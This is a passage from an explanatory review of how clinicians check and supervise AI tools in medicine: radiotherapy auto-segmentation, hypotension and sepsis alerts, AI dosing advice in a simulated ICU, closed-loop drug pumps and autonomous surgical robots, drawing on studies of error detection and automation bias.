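The researchers reran every session in a simulator without the edits to see whether the edits mattered. They checked whether at least 98% of the target, as staff had outlined it, would still have received 95% of the prescribed dose. The unedited plans passed in 95% of sessions for the large area that includes the whole bladder and nearby lymph nodes, but in only 65% for the smaller area around the tumour, which needs a higher dose. In the worst cases, only about 70% of that smaller area would have received enough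 dose.

Other studies suggest that organs need less correction than targets. In *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment*, 98.6% of the AI's organ outlines needed minor changes or none, but 22.2% of its high-dose target outlines needed major corrections or were unusable. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* found no difference in dose between plans based on edited and unedited organ outlines. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom found gross errors in head and neck organs so rare that they think people may soon not need to inspect every outline, if automatic checks are good enough. This is plausible for organs with clear edges, but extending it to targets would be risky.

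A low edit rate can be misleading. Kalinauskaite and colleagues tried three methods of producing the target outline, and physicians corrected it in 61%, 51% and 11% of sessions. With the third method, the software built the target from the outlines of the prostate and seminal vesicles by fixed rules. Physicians could change the target only by editing the organ outlines, which may have discouraged small corrections. Radiographers, who operate the treatment machines, had already reviewed those outlines, and the prostate outline needed correction in 82% of sessions. Total session times did not differ significantly, so much of the work had probably moved from physicians to radiographers.

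### Physicians correct only part of the error

When physicians edit a wrong outline, they may stop too soon. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, 2026) tested this at University Hospital Essen with scans of bladder cancer patients. They chose 13 parts of the target where two computer methods disagreed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks such as bone to establish the right position. Thirteen physicians corrected the outlines without knowing which method had produced them. The physicians had about ten minutes per case, similar to the review time in Amsterdam.

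The outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). On average, physicians left about 70% of the error uncorrected. The best physician left 43%, and the worst left all of it.

The physicians usually made larger changes to the worse outline, so they often noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't move the outline far enough. The target has no clear edge, which may partly explain this, but uncertainty alone would scatter the corrected outlines around the right position, not shift them towards the starting point. This looks like automation bias, though milder than accepting the AI's output outright.

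Physicians with more than two years' experience removed about 12 to 13 percentage points more of the error than less experienced physicians did. Combining the corrections of all 13 physicians hardly helped, since the combined outline still contained about 62% of the error. A second reviewer who starts from the same wrong outline may therefore add little.

These results also suggest that Azzarouali and colleagues' figures are too favourable to the AI. The researchers judged the unedited plans against outlines that staff had edited, and those outlines probably still contained some of the AI's errors.

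The effect on treatment is harder to judge. There were only 13 problem areas in Essen. With a 3 mm margin, five of them (38%) would have received too little radiation without any correction, and three (23%) after the combined correction. A 7 mm margin reduced the number to one. The areas were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and errors partly cancel out over a course of treatment if they fall in a different place each day, but not if they recur in the same place.

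### Planted errors in finished plans

Nobody appears to have published a study that plants errors in live adaptive sessions. The closest experiment, *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), had no waiting patient. It used a prototype that draws the outlines and makes the plan automatically once a person enters the dose and margins. Five of the 20 prostate cancer plans it made contained deliberate mistakes in these entries. Five physicists reviewed all 20 plans as they normally would.

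Two plans had the wrong dose. Four physicists caught the error in one and three caught it in the other, a detection rate of 70%, although the paper gives an overall rate of 80%. No physicist questioned a correct dose.

The physicists did much worse with margins, which were wrong in four plans. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors, even though the target label in two of the plans included "NonStandardMargin". The other three caught every error but also wrongly flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct plans. The last of these flagged 18 of the 20 plans in total, and someone who picked 18 at random would catch all four errors more than half the time. The physicists' years of experience made no visible difference.

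A margin is hard to check by eye because it surrounds a three-dimensional shape. Some physicists tried to recreate it in their own software, but different programs draw margins slightly differently, so correct plans looked wrong. Actual margin errors reduced the dose that reached nearly all of the intended prostate area from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (the unit of radiation dose), below the required 57.

The study was small, and people, not the AI, made the mistakes. But the physicists had a written protocol with the correct margins and no patient on the table, so there is little reason to expect them to do better in a live session. Court and colleagues now plan to have the software fill in each hospital's usual margins and warn anyone who changes them, which should prevent some of these errors rather than leave them for a reviewer to find.

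### Predicted failures and real incidents

Before starting adaptive treatment, many departments do a hazard analysis. Staff list what could go wrong at each step and score how likely and how serious each failure would be, and often how easily someone would notice it. Balaji and colleagues combined 11 such analyses and counted 300 possible failures, 49.6% of them ranked as high risk. Human and procedural errors accounted for 144 of the failures and outlining for 124. They note that a separate analysis at five UK centres in 2026 also found outlining, dose calculation and plan review to be the riskiest steps.

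These scores are opinions about risk, not counts of errors. Departments new to adaptive treatment tend to rate more failures as high risk than experienced ones do. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* that an analysis made in advance relies on imagination, so they logged every irregularity during their first year and revised their analysis. Adaptive treatment can also remove risks. Balaji and colleagues cite one hospital where the overall risk score fell after it switched from conventional treatment.

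Checks during treatment can catch mistakes that were missed beforehand. Forghani, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training*, collected 41 incidents from two institutions. In one, someone had drawn part of a pancreatic target outside the permitted area, and the treatment team only noticed on a scan taken partway through the session. If the session had continued, part of the liver would have received the full tumour dose.

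In another case, a second scan served as a hold point. It showed that the stomach had moved into the high-dose area after the team approved the plan. The staff waited five minutes, scanned again, saw no change and cancelled the session. According to a reconstruction, the small bowel would have received about 10 gray, above the session limit of 6.6 gray.

Forghani and colleagues recreated their incidents in a simulator to train staff. Hospitals could plant errors in the same kind of simulator and count how many errors teams miss, a number they cannot get from incident reports.

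### Who has to be there

According to Guberina and colleagues, current systems require qualified clinicians to approve the AI's outlines, and both a physician and a medical physicist to approve the new plan. They also cite professional guidance that the radiation oncologist in charge of the treatment should make the final check of how the scans align, and either correct any remaining error or allow for it in the margin.

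The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) provides a model form for adaptive sessions, with space for the reason for adapting, the covering physician's notes and the date, and a physicist's record of which outlines were edited. As Chuong, Raldow and colleagues (2022) note in *Adaptive radiation therapy physician guidelines*, the covering physician often didn't prescribe the original plan, and so depends on a colleague's notes to know what the target was meant to include.

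Keeping a physician at the machine for half an hour per patient is expensive, and hospitals increasingly hand the task to other staff. In the lung cancer programme described in *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy*, a physician leads the first session and at least one a week. Physicists lead the others, and staff check those sessions again afterwards. In Amsterdam, a doctor and a physicist supported the first five sessions for each patient with cervical cancer. Trained radiographers then took over, following a traffic-light protocol in which green meant continue, orange meant consult an expert after treatment, and red meant stop and call one immediately. Shepherd and colleagues report that rules in the UK, Canada and Australia make it easier to delegate in this way, while the law in some countries reserves these decisions for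 doctors or physicists.

*Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer target volume contouring* (Williams, Mohajer and colleagues, 2025) found that trained radiographers' bladder targets agreed closely with those of oncologists, and that plans based on the radiographers' targets gave acceptable doses. *Feasibility of Therapist‐Driven MR‐Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Disease* (Moreira, Li and colleagues) reached a similar conclusion for cancers that had spread to only a few places. These studies show that radiographers can outline about as well as doctors, but not that either group reliably corrects a wrong AI outline. The Essen results suggest that doctors often don't.

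A review after the session comes too late to correct that day's dose, but it can prevent the same mistake the next day. It protects a patient with 25 sessions much better than one who has only five, each with a large dose. It can also reveal faults that nobody could see during treatment. In *Retrospective log‐based quality assurance of real‐time MLC adaptation*, Crowe and Kairn examined the records of 1,566 treatments on a machine that adjusts its beam to follow movement. They found a rare error, which the manufacturer then fixed worldwide.

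### Can more checking make treatment less accurate?

Some researchers argue that staff spend too long on small edits. In *Quantification and dosimetric impact of intra‐fractional bladder changes* (Valencia Lozano, Buss and colleagues, 2025), full bladders grew by an average of 3.4 mL per minute, or about 67 mL over the 20 minutes that adaptation took. Kalinauskaite and colleagues found that each extra minute between the scans multiplied the odds of a visible change in the treated area by about 1.1, so ten extra minutes would make the odds about 2.6 times as high. In *Adaptation Time as a Determinant of the Dosimetric Effectiveness*, the delay greatly reduced the benefit of adapting in about half of the treatment courses aimed at one part of a full bladder.

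Azzarouali and colleagues estimate that manual corrections add five minutes to a bladder session, a delay that can require up to 3 mm of extra margin. Together with the Essen results, this gives a rough idea of when an edit is worthwhile. If an outline is wrong by 4 mm, the average physician removes 30% of the error, or 1.2 mm, while the bladder wall may move 3 mm, so the edit could easily do more harm than good. At 10 mm, the physician removes 3 mm and the two effects are about equal. At 20 mm, the physician removes 6 mm and the edit is clearly worth making. For the best physician in Essen, who removed 57% of the error, the break-even point would be about 5 mm.

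This calculation probably overstates the harm from editing. The 3 mm is an upper estimate, and the bladder moves mostly at the top, so a correction elsewhere reduces accuracy less. Empty bladders filled at only 0.8 mL per minute. In Berlin, minor corrections took no measurable extra time, while major ones added 5.6 minutes. Valencia Lozano and colleagues also found that when the bladder was the target, the margin lost some dose during the wait but the target largely kept its coverage.

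The case for skipping small edits is stronger than the case for skipping the review. Barten and colleagues cite a study in which 3.7% of the adapted outlines for high-dose lymph nodes were off by more than 30 mm in places. Someone has to look at every outline to find errors like that. Skipping edits also saves time. In *Feasibility of Conebeam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for neoadjuvant treatment*, a study of rectal cancer, reviewing the target took four minutes if staff left it unchanged and nine if they edited it.

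The sensible rule is to inspect everything but correct only errors that could leave part of the target without enough dose. Under a similar rule in Amsterdam, staff are supposed to correct a target outline if the error extends beyond the margin, but they often corrected smaller errors too. They also found part of the uterus outside the margin in 8.1% of sessions just before treatment and in 11.2% after treatment, usually a small part far from the tumour. When they tried to fix this before treating, for example by asking the patient to empty her bladder, part of the uterus was still outside the margin in 27 of 57 sessions.

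Staff could also review plans more carefully when the anatomy has changed more. In Azzarouali and colleagues' simulation, unedited plans gave the tumour area too little dose in 17% of sessions when the bladder's volume was within 50 mL of its volume on the original scan, but in 54% when it differed by more than 150 mL. Software could calculate this difference as soon as it has outlined the bladder, before anyone starts editing.

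## How are AI-guided drug and fluid decisions checked?

An anaesthetist or intensive care doctor may have to decide every few minutes whether to give more fluid or change the dose of a drug, whereas a radiotherapy team can build its review around one scan and one new plan per session. With no picture to compare the AI's output with, the clinician has to judge whether a number makes sense for the patient. How they check it depends on whether the AI gives a warning, recommends a dose or changes the dose itself.

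| What the AI does | What the clinician can check | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of a problem | Whether the measurements are sound and the patient has a reason to get worse | The patient gets no extra treatment |
| Recommends a dose | Whether the dose is close to what they would have chosen | The old dose continues |
| Adjusts the dose | Whether the sensor, the target and the recent doses make sense | The machine keeps adjusting |

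### A warning of low blood pressure

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), made by Edwards Lifesciences, warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, an algorithm analyses 23 features of the pressure wave in an artery and estimates the risk that mean arterial pressure will drop below 65 mmHg. Staying below that level for long can damage the heart, kidneys and brain. *Intraoperative hemodynamic management in abdominal aortic surgery* explains that the monitor shows the risk as a score from 0 to 100. In most trials, anaesthetists acted when the score passed 80 or 85.

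An anaesthetist can judge whether a warning is plausible by looking for a reason for the blood pressure to fall. The monitor also shows readings, such as the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat, that help to distinguish a lack of fluid from a weak heart or relaxed blood vessels. In a lung surgery trial described in *Year in Review 2025*, clinicians gave fluid if the readings suggested it would help, and gave more only if the volume per beat then rose by at least 10%. This is a good way to check the treatment, but it doesn't show whether the warning was correct.

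Early studies found that HPI predicted more than 80% of falls in blood pressure and correctly gave no alarm more than 80% of the time when none followed. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argue that the way researchers selected their data made prediction look easier than it is. Suppose researchers take all their examples of stable patients from periods when the pressure stayed above 75. Every reading of 70 in the data then comes from a patient who is about to have low pressure, so a model can appear to predict the fall just by detecting that the pressure is already lowish. In a real operation, though, many patients stay at 70 without getting worse.

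*The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) compared HPI with an ordinary alarm that sounds when mean pressure falls to a fixed level. With the level set at 72 mmHg, low pressure followed 32.9% of the ordinary alarms and 31.9% of the HPI alarms. Some of the other alarms may also have been right, if the anaesthetist treated the patient in time. The results were so similar that Mulder and colleagues think the ordinary alarm could replace HPI. Staff can check the ordinary alarm against the pressure reading, but they can't recalculate an HPI score based on 23 features. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (Mulder, Florax and colleagues) is a published plan for a blinded randomised trial of the two alarms.

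### Less low pressure, but no fewer complications

Trials usually measure low blood pressure by multiplying how far it falls below 65 mmHg by how long it stays there, then dividing by the length of the operation. Ten minutes at 60 mmHg during a 200-minute operation gives 5 × 10 / 200, or 0.25 mmHg. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* reports that in the early 60-patient trial that found a fourfold reduction, the median was 0.10 mmHg with HPI and 0.44 mmHg without.

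Later trials also found that HPI guidance reduced low blood pressure, but patients did not recover better. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. HPI guidance shortened the time patients spent below 65 mmHg by about 20 minutes, but it did not significantly change the rates of kidney injury, complications or death. The clinicians knew which patients had HPI, which could have influenced how they managed blood pressure.

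*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned 917 patients to HPI-guided treatment or usual care. All 28 hospitals in the trial had previous experience with HPI. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients who received HPI-guided treatment and 7.0% of those who received usual care. Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% and 29.7%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

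The trial did not record whether anaesthetists followed the warnings, so ignored warnings could partly explain the result. In *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a pilot trial in head and neck surgery, clinicians followed the HPI protocol 70.6% of the time, which was enough to reduce low blood pressure. Ignored warnings are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

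Preventing short spells of mildly low pressure may do less good than doctors had hoped. PRETREAT, a Dutch trial, tested a related idea without HPI. Before surgery, a model estimated each patient's risk of low pressure, and anaesthetists then aimed for at least 70, 80 or 90 mmHg depending on that risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports that the researchers planned to enrol 5,000 patients but stopped early because a benefit had become so unlikely. Six months after surgery, patients with personal targets scored 17.7 on a 100-point disability scale, and those without scored 18.2. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a difference of at least 5 points would matter to patients, according to *Proactive vs reactive treatment of hypotension during surgery*.

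Acting on every warning may also have drawbacks. In a retrospective study of aortic surgery, *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, patients treated with HPI spent more time with high blood pressure, which suggests that some received too much treatment. An anaesthetist who sees a high score but finds no cause can therefore reasonably wait with a drug ready. The trials give little reason to think that waiting harms patients, as long as the anaesthetist promptly treats any fall in pressure.

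### Does confirming a sepsis alert save lives?

Doctors have more time to check a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but usually hours rather than days. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, searches hospital records for signs of sepsis. A clinician who receives an alert examines the patient and the record, then enters in the system whether they think the patient has sepsis.

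Clinicians evaluated alerts from the sepsis tool TREWS unusually reliably. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from another tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023.

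The Epic model also shows how a warning can seem to confirm a doctor's judgement without adding anything to it. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. It had learned partly from what doctors do when they are worried. An alert that reassures a doctor an hour after they order a blood culture largely reflects their own suspicion.

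The TREWS researchers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Their main comparison covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Rohatgi and Mathur give the reduction as 5.1 points, which is the upper end of the original paper's confidence interval.

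Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the comparison can't show how many would have died without TREWS. Whether quick confirmation prevented deaths is also unclear. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may go unanswered because the team is small or overwhelmed, and those conditions could harm the patient with or without an alert.

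An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 patients are on well-staffed wards, where clinicians confirm 80% of alerts promptly and 12% of patients die. Another 1,000 are on overstretched wards, where clinicians confirm 40% promptly and 20% of patients die. Suppose also that confirmation itself has no effect on whether patients die.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
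| Confirmed within three hours | 800 + 400 = 1,200 | 96 + 80 = 176 | 14.7% |
| Not confirmed in time | 200 + 600 = 800 | 24 + 120 = 144 | 18.0% |

In this example, the death rate is 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, even though confirming an alert saves nobody. The TREWS researchers found the same difference. The real wards probably differed less than the ones in the example, and the researchers adjusted for many differences between patients. Quick confirmation could also plausibly help, because it can lead to earlier antibiotics. The example shows only that staffing alone could produce a difference of this size.

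*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that combined 18 studies of deaths, found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems than without them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the clinician's check from the effect of the alert. A hospital could test the check more directly by randomly choosing whether to call a second clinician when an alert has gone unanswered for an hour. If fewer patients died when a second clinician was called, differences in staffing between wards could not explain the result, because the calls were assigned at random.

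### Did clinicians ignore the predictions in ORACLE?

Some AI warnings cover days rather than minutes. In the Perioperative ORACLE trial, reported in *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2024), 89 anaesthesia clinicians working remotely reviewed the health records of 5,071 surgical patients and predicted which would die within 30 days or have a kidney injury within a week. For some patients, they also saw a model's predictions.

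The researchers scored accuracy by how often a patient who had the complication received a higher predicted risk than a patient who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. For deaths, clinicians scored 0.793 with the model and 0.780 without it. For kidney injury, they scored 0.734 with the model and 0.688 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In ORACLE, clinicians who saw the model's predictions agreed with them considerably more than clinicians who did not. For kidney injury, agreement was 0.79 against 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that clinicians did not anchor to their own predictions, which is how Rohatgi and Mathur explain the trial's result. Seeing the model's predictions did not make clinicians clearly more accurate, but that could be because the model was not much better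 than they were. ORACLE is therefore weak evidence that clinicians reject good advice.

The trial is also weak evidence that the predictions were useless. Only 98 patients died, so it could have missed a real improvement in predicting deaths. The confidence interval for kidney injury ran from almost no change to a gain of 0.091, so a modest benefit is quite possible. Palla and colleagues (2021) did find that a model improved anaesthetists' predictions of low blood pressure in the recovery room.

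Better predictions would help patients only if somebody acted on them. The researchers ran ORACLE inside a much larger trial, TECTONICS, as *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* describes. A remote team in TECTONICS watched operations and advised the anaesthetists in theatre, partly using machine-learning forecasts. King, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, compared this support with usual care in 71,927 operations and found no significant effect on deaths, kidney injury, respiratory failure or delirium. The remote team sent alerts about only about 2,000 of the roughly 36,000 patients assigned to it, so most patients' treatment may not have changed.

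### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

A recommended dose is easier to check than a prediction, because a doctor can compare it with the dose they would have given. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London tested how well doctors do this by giving them dangerous advice (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). The 38 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse.

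Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor did an examination and chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The doctor then saw the AI's recommendation and could change the doses. Doctors also said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with far too much or too little fluid, noradrenaline or both. In one case, the AI advised a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

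The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague probably would have stopped most of these doses. However, doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice, so a request for help doesn't necessarily mean they had noticed a problem.

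These doctors told good advice from bad much better than the surgeons who accepted three in five wrong incision lines. If 10 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors with these rates would accept about 2 unsafe ones and 64 safe ones. Unsafe advice would then make up under 3% of what they accepted, compared with 8% for the surgeons.

The doctors had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were so extreme that most specialists would have considered them inappropriate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A dose that is wrong by 30% would be much harder to catch, partly because the doctors' own initial doses varied widely for the same patient. Given that variation, the doctors may also have stopped some of the "safe" advice simply because it differed from their usual practice.

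The doctors also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation. This probably helped, since a doctor who has just chosen a low dose will notice a recommendation for a very high one. Because every doctor in the experiment did this, nobody knows how much it helped. A hospital could easily try this rule, but it would be hard to maintain if the AI gives new advice every hour.

Refusing a recommendation does not completely remove its influence. The researchers measured influence by dividing the change in the doctor's dose by the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's. For example, a doctor who starts at 0.2, sees advice of 0.6 and ends at 0.3 has moved a quarter of the way. By this measure, the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. But the unsafe noradrenaline advice was further from the doctors' first doses, and it shifted their doses by an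 average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. Similarly, radiotherapy physicians in Essen noticed a bad outline but left most of the error in place.

Senior doctors stopped slightly more unsafe advice than juniors (83% compared with 79%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, accepted an unsafe dose they had first stopped.

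### Doctors looked at the bad advice, not at the reasons for it

The AI screen showed four kinds of explanation, including which measurements mattered most and how the dose was expected to affect the patient's risk of death. In theory, these would help a doctor work out why a recommendation was wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors looked.

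The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation slightly more often when the advice was unsafe (94 times against 75), but the difference was not statistically significant. They also did not look back at the chart or the patient monitor significantly more often. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own, without investigating how the AI had reached it.

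The doctors still rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations. A hospital that only asks staff whether they like the explanations could easily conclude that the explanations help catch errors.

The experiment could not show whether explanations work, because every recommendation came with all four explanations. Nagendran and colleagues also note that they had too few doctors to detect a modest difference in attention. Still, the experiment and the Johns Hopkins study of X-ray alignment, in which explanations raised trust without clearly improving judgement, give hospitals little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard.

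### When the pump adjusts itself

In the simulation, somebody asked the doctor every time whether to stop the dose. A closed-loop system keeps comparing its measurements with a target and changes the dose without a doctor's decision each time. Intensive care already has a human version of this loop. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors usually set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the drug within reasonable limits. A closed-loop pump makes those adjustments instead of the nurse. Many such pumps follow fixed mathematical rules, without machine learning, but supervising them poses much the same problem.

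Suppose the target blood pressure is 75 mmHg, and the pump raises the noradrenaline rate by 1 mL per hour for every 5 mmHg below the target. At a pressure of 65, it adds 2 mL per hour. If it measures every 20 seconds but the drug takes a minute to work, it will read 65 three times and add 6 mL per hour in total, and the pressure will overshoot. Designers therefore limit how quickly the dose can change and set a maximum that the pump cannot exceed without a person's approval.

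Before starting, the anaesthetist can check the target, the limits, the drug in the syringe and the position of the sensor. During the operation, the anaesthetist has to watch the dose as well as the blood pressure, because a pressure that stays on target can be misleading. If the patient is bleeding slowly, the pump will keep the pressure at 75 mmHg by giving more and more noradrenaline, and the rising dose may be the first visible sign of the bleeding.

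A faulty sensor is harder to spot. If a pressure sensor connected to an artery slips 20 cm below the level of the heart, it reads about 15 mmHg too high. The screen shows 75 when the true pressure is 60, so the pump does not act. The anaesthetist needs to check the reading at scheduled times against a separate measurement, such as an arm cuff. HPI has the same weakness, since it also depends on the pressure wave.

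If the signal disappears altogether, the machine should sound an alarm and fall back to a safe state until a person takes over. The safe state depends on the drug. Stopping a sedative is often the cautious choice, but suddenly stopping noradrenaline can make blood pressure collapse, so it may be safer to hold the last steady dose while the anaesthetist switches to manual control.

Randomised trials of closed-loop anaesthesia and blood pressure control, most of them small, have generally found that machines keep a measurement within its target range for more of the time than people do. This is an advantage when the anaesthetist is busy, but it may not improve patients' recovery. In the HPI trials, the numbers on the monitor also improved, but recovery did not. Time in range is also a poor measure of how well clinicians supervise the machines. To test supervision, researchers would need to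 plant sensor faults in a simulator and time how long clinicians take to notice them.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that manufacturers consider whether supervising clinicians will rely on the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or lose the skill to give the drug by hand. It also covers alarms, fallback modes and the training users need. These concerns are well founded, because clinicians are most likely to have to take over when a sensor has failed or the patient is unstable. An anaesthetist who takes over after two hours without adjusting the drug needs to see the current dose and how it has changed before choosing the next one.

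## Can a surgeon supervise a robot that acts on its own?

Surgeons can supervise a robot that acts on its own, but they can't rely on quick reflexes. A surgeon watching a robot cut beside an artery may have less than a second to step in, while an anaesthetist who takes over from a faulty pump may have a minute or more before the patient is in serious trouble. The robot therefore has to move slowly near anything dangerous and stop before any step that can't be undone. So far, robots have done most of their independent surgery on animal organs and artificial models, with a few early uses in patients.

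### What robots have done by themselves

The best-known demonstration comes from Johns Hopkins University. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders it had not encountered in training. It succeeded all eight times without human intervention. The gallbladders were outside the animals' bodies, so there was no breathing or real bleeding. Jacobs leaves this out when he writes that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously. The robot also did only part of the operation. It did not do the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, and people loaded the clips and changed the instruments.

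The robot uses two neural networks. One takes camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary words, such as "move the left gripper closer", and the other turns the instruction into movement. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the researchers trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations. In some, a person deliberately created a problem, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover.

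This training seems to have worked. ZME Science reports that the robot completed all 17 steps in each of eight procedures and corrected itself about six times per procedure, or about once every three steps. In one case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once before the robot redirected it to one.

These corrections make the robot more reliable but harder to supervise. When the clip applier heads for both tubes, the surgeon can't know whether the robot is about to correct itself. Stopping it every time would interrupt each operation about six times unnecessarily, but a surgeon who learned to wait would also wait when the robot failed to correct itself.

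Eight successes are also too few to estimate reliably how often the robot would fail. A robot that fails in one operation out of four has about a 10% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Operating on a living animal is a harder test. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* reports that a robot called Toumai removed a living pig's gallbladder. The robot got 88% of the steps right on the first attempt and completed the others after adjusting itself.

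The first uses in patients involved much more human control. In July 2025, a robot made by Monogram Technologies cut the bone for a knee replacement in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reports that the company called this the first fully autonomous knee replacement done with a saw, and that the operation is part of a trial of 102. Zimmer Biomet has since bought Monogram, and in February it described the autonomous version as still in clinical trials (Zimmer Biomet, 2026).

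In October 2025, Uday Devgan performed the first robotic cataract operations on patients, using a system called Polaris. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of the ten operations, and partly controlled and partly supervised it in the other five. There were no complications, but ten patients are far too few to measure the risk of a rare one.

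A product's name can make it sound more autonomous than it is. BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Robot Autopilot Used in World-First Spine Surgery* (2026) describes an April 2026 operation in Virginia that used Medtronic's Stealth AXiS Autopilot. The system combines planning, tracking of the vertebrae and guidance from a robotic arm, but it does not operate by itself.

### One supervised cycle

In principle, supervision is a short cycle in which the robot proposes a movement, the surgeon approves it, and the robot carries it out while the surgeon watches and can stop it. Polaris follows this pattern, according to its co-founder Jean-Pierre Hubschman. *The Robotic Revolution in Cataract Surgery* (Krader, 2023) reports that the system reconstructs the anatomy of the eye and proposes a path, which the surgeon validates before the robot follows it.

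*A Supervised Autonomous Resection and Retraction Framework for Transurethral Enucleation* (Smith, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that removes the middle lobe of an enlarged prostate through the urethra. One thin arm pushes tissue aside and another cuts with an electric current. The researchers tested the final version once, on a model made of hydrogel, a soft material that cuts like real tissue.

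Before the procedure, software used a CT scan to plan cuts in layers 2 mm apart. The operator registered the scan by touching ten points on the model with the robot's tool. The cycle then went as follows:

1. The operator gives the command "retract". A neural network looks at the live image, generates 1,000 possible pushes and selects the most likely one, based on what surgeons did in training. The operator can choose the second most likely instead.
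2. The robot pushes the tissue aside.
3. The operator gives the command "resect". The robot follows the next planned cut at 5 mm per second.
4. The operator watches and then gives the next command.

The operator's "resect" command started each cut, which then followed the planned path. The procedure took 35 minutes and 20 pushes, and the operator removed one last strand of tissue by hand.

The robot removed 78.2% of the lobe. Perfect execution of the plan would have removed 80.5%, so Smith and colleagues report that it achieved 97.1% of the target. The total volume removed can be close to the target even when the robot makes mistakes, because a cut that is too deep in one place can offset a cut that is too shallow in another.

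Smith and colleagues call the procedure "fundamentally unreliable" without live sensing to guide the cutting. The planned cuts are fixed to the scan, but the lobe changes shape whenever the robot pushes it. In this version, only the operator could notice that a cut no longer matched the tissue.

### Approving each step or the whole strategy

A surgeon could approve each of the robot's movements or approve a whole strategy at the start. Approving a whole strategy gives the surgeon time to study the plan, but the tissue may have moved by the time the robot cuts it.

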